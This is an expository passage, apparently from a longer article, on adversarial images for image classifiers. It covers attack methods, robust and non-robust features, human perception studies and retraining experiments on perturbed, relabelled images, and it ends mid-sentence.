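# Non-robust features and whether adversarial images exploit cues humans can perceive

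## What adversarial images are and what it means to perceive their cues

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered or constructed so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs of various things that a neural network labelled correctly and made hard-to-see changes to the pixels, after which the network labelled the pictures "ostrich". A person looking at the altered pictures still sees the same things as before.

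The network sorts ordinary photographs well, so its training must have captured something of what ostriches look like. In the altered image, it may have responded to noise that happens to disrupt this particular network's calculations. Or it may have responded to a visual cue that does go with ostriches in photographs, and that people either cannot see or see and disregard. More than ten years of research have not settled the question. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, find no consensus on the underlying mechanism, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

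### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The network passes them through a series of layers, whose calculations depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and arrives at one score for each class it has labels for. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most of this research uses, has 1,000 classes in its standard version. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If z_c is the score of class c for image x, then

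p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the highest becomes the label. An ordinary classifier of this type has no way to answer "none of these", so even a picture of nothing gets a label.

Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves all the weights to lower the loss. The input gradient comes from the same kind of calculation, but the weights stay fixed and the calculation gives how the loss would change if each pixel value moved a little. The result is one number, positive or negative, for each pixel value, so the gradient can be displayed as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness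 May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe it as showing where the input affects the loss most strongly.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe the standard procedure as a search. Any change to the image, such as a little more red in one pixel, shifts the output probabilities slightly, and the attacker looks for a combination of changes that shifts them a long way. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class and accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen class t. In the targeted case the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that makes log p(t | x′) as large as possible, on the condition that

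|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 8, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

The search itself is short. The attacker computes the input gradient of log p(t | x), raises every pixel value by a small fixed step where the gradient is positive, and lowers it by the same step where the gradient is negative. Values that have strayed beyond the budget go back to its edge. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this repeated procedure, projected gradient descent, the standard attack. An older method takes a single step that spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method,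 and in its untargeted form it is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓ L the input gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose there are 150,528 values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If each value moves by one level out of 255, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a model that chooses between two classes, that multiplies the odds of one against the other by roughly 365. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.015, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of the phenomenon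 this arithmetic explains, but it shows why a perturbation has to be computed and why ordinary camera noise does not do the same damage.

The budget limits changes in pixel values, which is only a proxy for limiting what people can see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which is almost indistinguishable to a person but changes many pixel values by a lot. Conversely, removing a few important edges can alter what a person sees while changing the image only slightly in pixel distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) similarly concludes that no pixel p-norm tracks well the point at which people judge two images to be just noticeably different. Two perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ in how visible they are.

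### Perturbed photographs, fooling images and patches

The textbook example of a perturbed photograph is Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, which a network labels "gibbon" once the perturbation is added. The perturbation budget was just under one level on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. When magnified enough to be visible, the perturbation looks like coloured static, and nobody can make out a gibbon in it.

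A fooling image is generated from scratch, not made by altering a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps, for each class, whichever image gets the highest probability so far. One is a field of static that a network labels "lion" with near certainty. They also produced images with regular patterns, and some of these give a person more cues to the label. For example, the one labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background.

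Adversarial patches are meant for the physical world. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, and a network changed its label for the scene from "banana" to "toaster". People can easily see the sticker, which replaces whatever it covers, with no limit on how much the pixels can change. Brown and colleagues optimised the patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so it can be used without knowing the scene in advance.

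### Transfer, standard models and robust models

A perturbation computed on one network often works on another, even one with a different design or different training images. Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect, called transfer, in the same paper as the ostrich images. Transfer lets an attacker target a model whose weights are secret by computing the perturbation on a substitute. It also makes the noise explanation harder to defend, because a quirk of one network's arithmetic should not carry over to a network that someone else trained on other pictures. If perturbations do carry information about the target class, we can ask whether they also transfer to people.

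The main defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images as they are, the procedure of Mądry and colleagues minimises the loss on the worst versions of them that the budget allows:

minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(x + δ, y) ].

The training software takes a batch of images, perturbs them by running projected gradient descent against the current network, and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the perturbed images their correct labels. It then repeats the process on the next batch, using the updated network. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained only on unperturbed images is called a standard model.

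"Robust" always means robust to a given perturbation budget. Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Robustness in this sense is also narrower than human-like vision. Tsipras and colleagues argue that it should bring a model closer to human vision, since training for robustness makes the network ignore changes that people ignore too. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that even if a model's labels are stable near natural photographs, its category boundaries may not match people's.

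### A mistake, whether or not anyone can see the change

Many descriptions of adversarial images make invisibility part of the definition. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They adopt a definition by Goodfellow and others, on which an adversarial example is an input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This leaves open whether adversarial examples can also fool people. If the changes to an image had to be imperceptible, no adversarial image could fool a person, because a change that altered a person's answer would have altered what that person perceived. The same would follow if the definition required the model's answer to differ from human judgement. Either requirement would settle by definition whether adversarial images can fool people, which experiments are supposed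 to find out.

To call a classification a mistake, we need to know the image's true class. A perturbed photograph is, strictly, no longer a photograph of anything, and Elsayed and colleagues concede that it is philosophically difficult to say what its true class is. They keep the label that people gave the original, assuming that a small change does not alter the class. This rule works for perturbed photographs, but it can't be applied to fooling images because they have no original.

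Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, find no consistent definition of "adversarial example" in the literature and sort attacks by what the attacker is free to do. Under the strictest rule, the attacker must change a given image so that no one can tell it from the original. A looser rule allows obvious changes as long as the content survives, as when someone crops and re-films a boxing match to get an illegal stream past a copyright filter. The loosest rule allows any input. They also observe that adversaries have long used camouflage and disguise to fool people.

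### Four senses of perceiving a cue

If the definition of an adversarial image doesn't settle what is visible, then whether people can perceive the cue is several separate questions, and studies that appear to contradict each other have often addressed different ones.

*Noticing* is detecting that something has changed. Someone who sees specks on a photocopy has noticed them, even if they don't know what the specks are. Researchers test noticing by showing people images and asking whether anyone has tampered with them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this at several perturbation budgets in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Sometimes people fail to notice a perturbation only because the screen can't display it. Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that some versions of the panda perturbation are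 too small to change any pixel on a monitor.

*Deciphering* is matching the change to the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone compare it to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. In their experiments, people saw an adversarial image with two or more candidate labels and had to "think like a machine" and pick the one the machine had chosen. But a correct answer may require very little, since someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" can match a golden blob to "bagel" by colour alone. A critical reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, makes this objection and attributes much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses.

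A cue can also influence people who cannot name it. For example, someone may find a portrait friendlier when the corners of the mouth are raised very slightly, but have no idea why. Experiments test for this by making participants choose from a few given answers when the obvious content of the picture doesn't determine the choice. Elsayed and colleagues showed each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed it with random patterns to interrupt further visual processing, and asked which of two classes it belonged to. Veerabadran and colleagues set no time limit. They showed two differently perturbed versions of one photograph and asked, for instance, which was more like a cat. A good control is to flip the perturbation before adding it to the picture, so that it adds as much noise but no longer fits the picture.

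*Relying* on a cue means using it in ordinary recognition. Someone who recognises a friend across a street by the friend's walk relies on the walk, and will miss the friend when the friend has a limp. To test for reliance, researchers can make the cue and the rest of the picture point to different answers under normal viewing, and see which answer people give. The toaster sticker beside the banana sets up this conflict. Reznik and colleagues use a related design. They generate images to which two robust models give different labels, and ask people to choose between the two labels. This compares whole categories and does not isolate a single cue, but it tests whether people sort pictures by the same boundaries as the models.

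None of the first three senses guarantees the fourth. The portrait shows how a cue can decide a choice between near-equals, but the same cue may have no effect when someone is looking at a plain photograph of a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, saying that in ordinary viewing the main content of the image influences people's answers so strongly that the perturbation no longer matters.

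*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that perturbations work by altering patterns that predict the class but that people find incomprehensible. Zhou and Firestone argue that people can often tell which label a machine has given an adversarial image, probably because the image shares visual features with the things it is mistaken for. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different images. Ilyas and colleagues are concerned with small perturbations spread over a whole photograph, whereas Zhou and Firestone mostly used images with a visible pattern. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. The two groups disagree about the perturbations in between, which are small enough to pass for noise and regular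 enough to transfer from one network to another.

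## Theory: how a cue can predict the class and be invisible

Ilyas and colleagues define a predictive pattern in a way that doesn't depend on what people can describe. Their definition is for a task with two classes, such as cats and trucks, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, but it extends to more classes.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or be a weighted sum of pixel values that people have no word for. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1.

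A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, which means that the average

E[ y · f(x) ]

over images and their labels is positive. Furriness would tend to be above 0 for cats, where y is +1, and below 0 for trucks, where y is −1, so the product tends to be positive for both. If the two classes are equally common, a usefulness of 1 means that the feature gives the label away every time.

Robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has altered each image in the most damaging way allowed:

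E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ],

where Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. If this average is still positive, f is a robust feature. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero and a robust usefulness below zero. On ordinary photographs it tends to point to the right class, but the adversary can make it point to the wrong one.

If the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, the worst case has an exact formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives:

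robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖_Σ.

Here a is the list of weights, ‖a‖∗ is the largest change in the sum that a perturbation of size 1 can cause, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum normally varies from image to image. So a feature is brittle when a perturbation can change it a lot compared with that variation.

Ordinary training takes no account of that last term. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w_f, adds the results and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

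−E[ y · (b + Σ_f w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ_f w_f · E[ y · f(x) ].

The only property of a feature that appears on the right side is its usefulness. Two features with a usefulness of 0.5 lower the loss equally when given the same weight, even if a change of one pixel level reverses one of them and barely moves the other. The losses used in practice are more complicated, but ordinary training still computes them on unperturbed images, so it doesn't account for how a feature behaves under attack. Adversarial training does, because it computes the loss at the worst δ.

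### Ten thousand weak cues

Tsipras and colleagues had already built a task in which the most accurate cue is also the most fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong cue equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the d weak cues is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1. In this example, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03.

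The sign of a single weak cue matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cues keeps the mean at 0.03 times the label but divides the standard deviation by √10,000, reducing it to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

If an adversary shifts every weak cue by 0.06 against the label, the expected value of their average changes from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the average has the right sign in only 0.13% of cases. The same shift doesn't change the sign of the strong cue, whose value is +1 or −1.

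| Cue | Correct, no attack | Correct after a shift of 0.06 | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak cue | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak cues | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Nobody could see a single weak cue. Its average values in the two classes differ by 0.06, while its values within each class have a standard deviation of 1. It would take about 2,200 examples of each class for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and an image supplies only one value of the cue. The attack is just as hard to see in any one place, because it moves each value by about a seventeenth of a standard deviation.

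Many tiny changes also add up to a large one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, but the weights in that model could have been arbitrary. Here the weights are on cues that carry some information about the label, and a model trained for accuracy does better by using them. Tsipras and colleagues point out that this may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Every classifier trained on this data will use the weak cues, so shifting those cues will fool all of them.

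More data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has an error rate of at most δ on unperturbed inputs, its robust accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p) against an adversary who can shift each value by 2η, where p is the reliability of the strong cue. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unperturbed inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong cue gets 95% on both. They also prove that when the weak cues are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d), ordinary training of a certain linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong cue.

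Real images show something similar. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Goh split images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into component patterns. The fine-grained components were both less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and none was useful and non-robust by itself. But when he added up the fragile components, each with the sign that fitted the label, the sum was both useful and non-robust.

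### Two ways of measuring distance

The weak-cue example has its fragile cues built in. Ilyas and colleagues use a more general model to ask where fragility comes from. Images of the two classes form two clouds of points with the same shape, centred at μ∗ and −μ∗:

x ~ N(y · μ∗, Σ∗).

The covariance matrix Σ∗ describes how widely each cloud spreads in every direction. The learner estimates the centre μ and the covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, then labels an image x with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

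Suppose there are only two directions, one wide and one narrow. In the wide direction, the class centres lie at +1 and −1, and the standard deviation is 1. In the narrow direction, the centres lie at +0.2 and −0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.1. The narrow direction is the better cue, giving the right label 97.7% of the time by itself, against 84.1% for the wide one. The classifier therefore gives it 20 times the weight, and is right 98.7% of the time using both. But the centres are only 0.4 apart in the narrow direction, and a well-aimed perturbation of that length cuts accuracy to 9%.

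The natural distance for this data is the Mahalanobis distance, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which measures a displacement v in standard deviations. The adversary's limit is on the Euclidean length, √(vᵀv). A step of 0.4 uses the same amount of that limit in either direction, but it covers four standard deviations in the narrow direction and less than half of one in the wide direction.

Theorem 1 turns this mismatch into a formula. The adversary moves each image to where it looks less likely under its own class's distribution, and pays a penalty proportional to the squared length of the move, at a rate C. (Ilyas and colleagues state the theorem without the square, but their proof needs it.) Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the loss by

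tr[ (I + (C·Σ∗ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d = Σ_i [ (C·σ_i / (C·σ_i − 1))² − 1 ],

where d is the number of directions and σ_i the variance in direction i. With C = 200, the narrow direction in the example, with a variance of 0.01, contributes 3, and the wide one contributes 0.01. If both directions shared the same total variance equally, the sum would be only 0.04. Ilyas and colleagues prove that for any fixed total variance the damage is smallest when the cloud is equally wide in every direction, in which case the two distances agree apart from scale. The centre μ∗ does not appear in the formula, however. A narrow direction adds to the loss even if the two classes don't differ in it at all, so the mismatch produces a useful non-robust feature only where a narrow direction also separates the classes.

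Theorem 2 describes what robust training does to the learner's estimates. The centre stays at μ∗, and the covariance becomes

Σ_r = ½Σ∗ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ∗ + ¼Σ∗² ),

where λ gets smaller as the perturbation budget grows. For a tiny budget λ is huge and the formula returns Σ∗. As the budget grows, the term (1/λ)·I adds the same amount of variance in every direction, which makes a great difference to a narrow direction and almost none to a wide one. The learned distance thus becomes a blend of the data's distance and the adversary's. The theorem covers only budgets below some threshold, and a relaxed version of the problem that fixes the perturbation's size on average and not for each image.

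In the two-direction example, λ = 50 corresponds to perturbations about 0.1 long. The adversary pushes images away from their class centre, mostly along the narrow direction, so the learner fits a wider distribution to them. The fitted standard deviation doubles to 0.2 in the narrow direction and rises from 1 to 1.02 in the wide one. The classifier now gives the narrow direction about five times the weight of the wide one, down from twenty times. Its ordinary accuracy drops from 98.7% to 96.5%, but its accuracy under the attack of length 0.4 rises from 9% to 47%.

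Ilyas and colleagues see robust training as imposing a prior, a preference among features set by whoever chose the distance that limits the adversary. They use the same theoretical model to explain why robust models' gradients look more meaningful. They also describe a case in which robustness need not reduce accuracy, because a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a non-robust one.

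### From "brittle" to "incomprehensible to humans"

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans" in their summary. *Natural Jammers* (2026) also presents them as imperceptible to people, while *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) more cautiously treats unrecognisability as a usual side effect of brittleness. But the definitions include only images, labels and the set Δ. Researchers bring in human perception when they choose Δ and assume that people ignore every change in it. Tsipras and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

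The choice of Δ can decide which features count as robust. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 weak cues, the adversary's limit is a Euclidean length of 2 instead of 0.06 for each value. Shifting all the weak cues by 0.06 would take a length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, so the adversary can no longer do it. A length of 2 can move their average by at most 0.02, and the average is then still right 84% of the time. But a length of 2 is enough to turn the strong cue from +1 into −1. The strong cue is now the non-robust feature and the average of the weak cues is the robust one, although neither the data nor human perception has changed.

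Scrambling gives another counterexample. If someone rearranges the pixels of every image in the same random order, each feature has a scrambled counterpart with exactly the same usefulness and robust usefulness, because pixel norms don't depend on where a pixel is. People would see only static, so a robust feature can be as incomprehensible as a non-robust one. Visibility also depends on which pixel changes the eye adds together. If the 10,000 weak cues were neighbouring pixels that all got brighter, their average would be the brightness of a patch, which people might well see. If half of them got darker instead, in no regular arrangement, together they would be just as predictive and just as brittle, but probably nobody would see the change.

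Brittleness supports different conclusions under different assumptions about people. If people give the same label after every perturbation in Δ, their label doesn't depend on the non-robust feature. They may still notice the feature, as someone can see grain in a photograph of a panda and still call it a panda. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues requires only this. If people cannot tell the perturbed image from the original at all, we can also conclude that they don't perceive the feature's value, because the value has changed and the image looks the same to them.

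Neither assumption is safe for a pixel norm. Ilyas and colleagues ran no tests on people. For CIFAR-10, they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That limit allows a change of about 2.3 levels out of 255 in every value, or a change of 127 levels in a single value. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) observe in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that both attacks and defences typically use such norms to measure perceptual similarity. The example of the slight rotation, however, shows how far a norm can depart from what people see. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that a limit on each pixel value also disregards how many pixels change, which matters to human observers.

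One remedy is to define Δ by a measure closer to perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a distance called LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network and correlates well with human judgements of similarity. It is still an imperfect measure, since it uses a network in place of people. In the behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, a distance based on a deep network's internal representation did not fit people's judgements of small changes, and neither did two other alternatives to pixel norms. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead has people choose, during the search, which candidate images look most like the original.

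Goh found a problem with the definition that even a perfect measure of visibility would not fix. A feature can be the sum of the strong cue from the example, which anyone could see, and a quantity unrelated to the label that a tiny perturbation can move a long way, such as the magnified average of 10,000 values of pure noise. If both parts have equal variance, the sum has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from the strong cue. Its robust usefulness against shifts of 0.06 is about −3.6, because the adversary can move the noise far enough to outweigh the cue. The definition therefore counts the sum as a useful non-robust feature, even though the part that predicts the class is easy to see. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that their framework allows such mixtures and leave a better definition to future work. They argue that their experiments with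 relabelled images rule out mixtures as the explanation of what networks learn.

The theory also covers fewer adversarial perturbations than its slogan suggests. It shows how a perturbation can work by reversing a useful feature, but Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that every perturbation works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the others "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

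Predictive patterns can be nearly invisible, whichever of these definitions is used. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail. People can hardly see what remains, yet the classifiers reached 50% accuracy. This shows that networks can learn from such detail, but it does not measure how much an ordinary network uses it when shapes and colours are also available. Yin and colleagues did find that standard models are highly sensitive to added noise at all but the coarsest scales, and that adversarial training greatly reduces their sensitivity to fine-grained noise.

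Faintness may explain why brittleness and invisibility so often go together. A low-contrast pattern is easy to overlook, and a small perturbation can erase or imitate it. But people may still be able to make sense of a faint pattern once its contrast is raised. Yin and colleagues had to raise the contrast to print theirs, rescaling the filtered images until the fine detail showed.

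## Training networks on relabelled adversarial images

In theory, a cue can be predictive, brittle and hard to see, but that doesn't establish whether photographs contain many such cues or whether ordinary attacks alter them. Because Ilyas and colleagues couldn't list a network's features and sort them individually, they edited the training images so that, as far as possible, only one kind of feature still predicted the label. They then trained a network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unedited photographs. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

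### Rebuilding images from a robust model's features

The first edited dataset, "robustified", keeps only what a robust model responds to. The second-to-last layer of such a model turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x), and the last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. Ilyas and colleagues treat the numbers as all the features the model uses.

Suppose x is a photograph of a frog. To rebuild it, they took another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and changed its pixels step by step to minimise

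‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where x_r is the image under construction. After 1,000 steps, the robust model's features had similar values for the new image and for the frog, and the new image got the label "frog". The random starting point matters because a feature that the robust model ignores should keep roughly the value it had in the truck. Across the whole dataset, such leftover values have nothing to do with the labels. This holds only approximately, since nobody can check that the procedure leaves all the other features alone.

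Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that predicts the label. In the rebuilt images, few features besides the robust model's should predict it, so a network trained on these images should be somewhat robust even though its training includes no adversarial images. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, both unaltered and under attacks of two sizes, measured by Euclidean length with pixel values from 0 to 1.

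| Training | Untouched | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a standard model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Training on the rebuilt images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from under 5% to 48%, and attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not lower it much. Adversarial training still achieves much higher accuracy. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and natural images. Under the same attack, the network correctly classified 77% of the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% of rebuilt test images and 48% of the natural test photographs.

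The robustness came from the adversarially trained model that guided the rebuilding of the images, so this method doesn't replace adversarial training. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that the result refutes any theory that a certain network design or training algorithm makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. The new network had the usual design and training, and only its images were different.

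The last row of the table is a control, in which Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard model's features in place of the robust model's. The robustness disappeared, so the rebuilding procedure alone does not produce it. The control images mostly resemble their starting images rather than their labels, so the rebuilt image labelled "frog" still looks like a truck. Yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of untouched photographs correctly. Because the procedure doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, this result doesn't show whether a small perturbation could carry the information.

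### Perturbing, relabelling and retraining

The second experiment does limit the size of the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and used it to perturb every training image towards a target class t. If the image showed a dog and t was "cat", they ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network classify it as a cat, keeping the perturbation's Euclidean length within 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3 on Restricted ImageNet. They then labelled the perturbed dog image "cat".

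Next they trained a new network from scratch using only the perturbed images and their new labels. They then tested it on unaltered photographs, where the correct label for a dog was "dog".

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, t could be any class with equal probability, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten kept its true label. In the fixed version, t was always the class listed after the true one, so no image kept its true label. For example, if "cat" comes after "dog" on the list, every dog is labelled "cat".

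| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, although the perturbations were the only thing in their training data that systematically linked cat labels to real cats. They also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of the original test set.

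The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes are dogs. If each class supplies equally many test images, a program that always answers "dog" would score 58%. The networks can't have learned to do this from the labels, since random targets make all nine labels about equally common and fixed targets give the dog pictures another class's label. Even so, 64.4% would be only about six points above that program's score.

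Ilyas and colleagues describe the perturbed images as nearly indistinguishable from the originals and say that the labels would look wrong to a person. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows only what a network can learn from the perturbations, not whether people could notice them or learn with practice to match them to the target class.

### Why fixed targets are the harder test

A perturbation within the budget cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly. When target labels are chosen at random, that shift may be enough for a network to learn from. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1.

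Under random targets, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, with a feature value of 1.1 after the perturbation, and half are dogs, with a value of −0.9. The average is therefore 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and, by the same calculation, −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A network that learns this small difference will do well on real cats and dogs. It would have learned a robust and perhaps perfectly visible feature, which became correlated with the labels through the perturbation.

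Under fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and has a feature value of 0.9, while every dog is labelled "cat" and has a value of −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will call every real cat a dog. The leak is still there, but the misleading visible content outweighs it, so any correct predictions the network makes on unmodified photographs come despite the robust features.

The same reasoning applies to Goh's mixtures, which are features that combine a visible predictive cue with brittle noise. The perturbation would flip only the noise, leaving the visible cue in an image that now has the wrong label. A network that relied on mixtures would therefore fail on untouched photographs, but the networks in the experiment did not.

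Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often the fixed-target network followed the visible content. It could label an unmodified photo of a dog "dog", based on what it had learned from the perturbations, or "cat", the label that dog pictures had in its training set. Over all CIFAR-10 classes, it predicted the true class 43.7% of the time, the shifted label 16.2% of the time, and some other class the remaining 40%. So the network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content, even though both predicted its training labels. The same may not hold for ordinary networks, because 100 steps of optimisation may make the non-robust cues stronger than they are in a natural photograph.

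When a robust model computed the perturbations, the pattern reversed. Perturbations within the budget seldom change a robust model's answer, so they should add few predictive non-robust features. The fixed-target network gave the true class only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%. The random-target network still gave the true class 25.2% of the time, well above chance, probably because of the leak.

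### What the perturbations carry

If adversarial perturbations exploited only quirks of one network, the new network would have done no better than guessing on untouched photographs. Suppose the first network had given a large weight to a pattern that has no connection with cats in real photographs. The attack would add that pattern to every image labelled "cat", and the new network would learn to associate it with "cat", but the pattern would not help it classify untouched photographs. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that standard attacks work at least partly by altering features that help to classify ordinary images.

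The experiment also works when the second network has a different design, in which the first network's weights would have no meaning. This is evidence against the idea that the perturbed images somehow pass on those weights. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the second network copies features from the first, and argue that this is what they hypothesized, because copied features could only help on new photographs if they were predictive there.

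Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Perturbations confined to a few pixels also worked, though less well, giving 54.9% and 16.8% respectively. They then added perturbations to random noise, which rules out another kind of leak, where the original image already contains something that matches its new label, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture relabelled "horse". Networks trained on this noise recognised 28% to 33% of handwritten digits without having seen one. On CIFAR-10, however, the same method did no better than guessing. They suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for the learned features to carry over.

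They also proved why such learning can succeed, for a network with one hidden layer, two classes (+1 and −1) and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another as vectors. A network like this ends up making the same decisions as a linear function F, and the perturbation that best attacks F is

η = ε · t · Σ_k λ_k y_k x_k / ‖Σ_k λ_k y_k x_k‖,

where x_k are the training images, y_k their correct labels, λ_k positive weights and t the target, +1 or −1. The perturbation is thus a faint blend of training images, adding those of the target class and subtracting those of the other.

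For a new image z, the decision of a network trained on the relabelled set depends on the sign of

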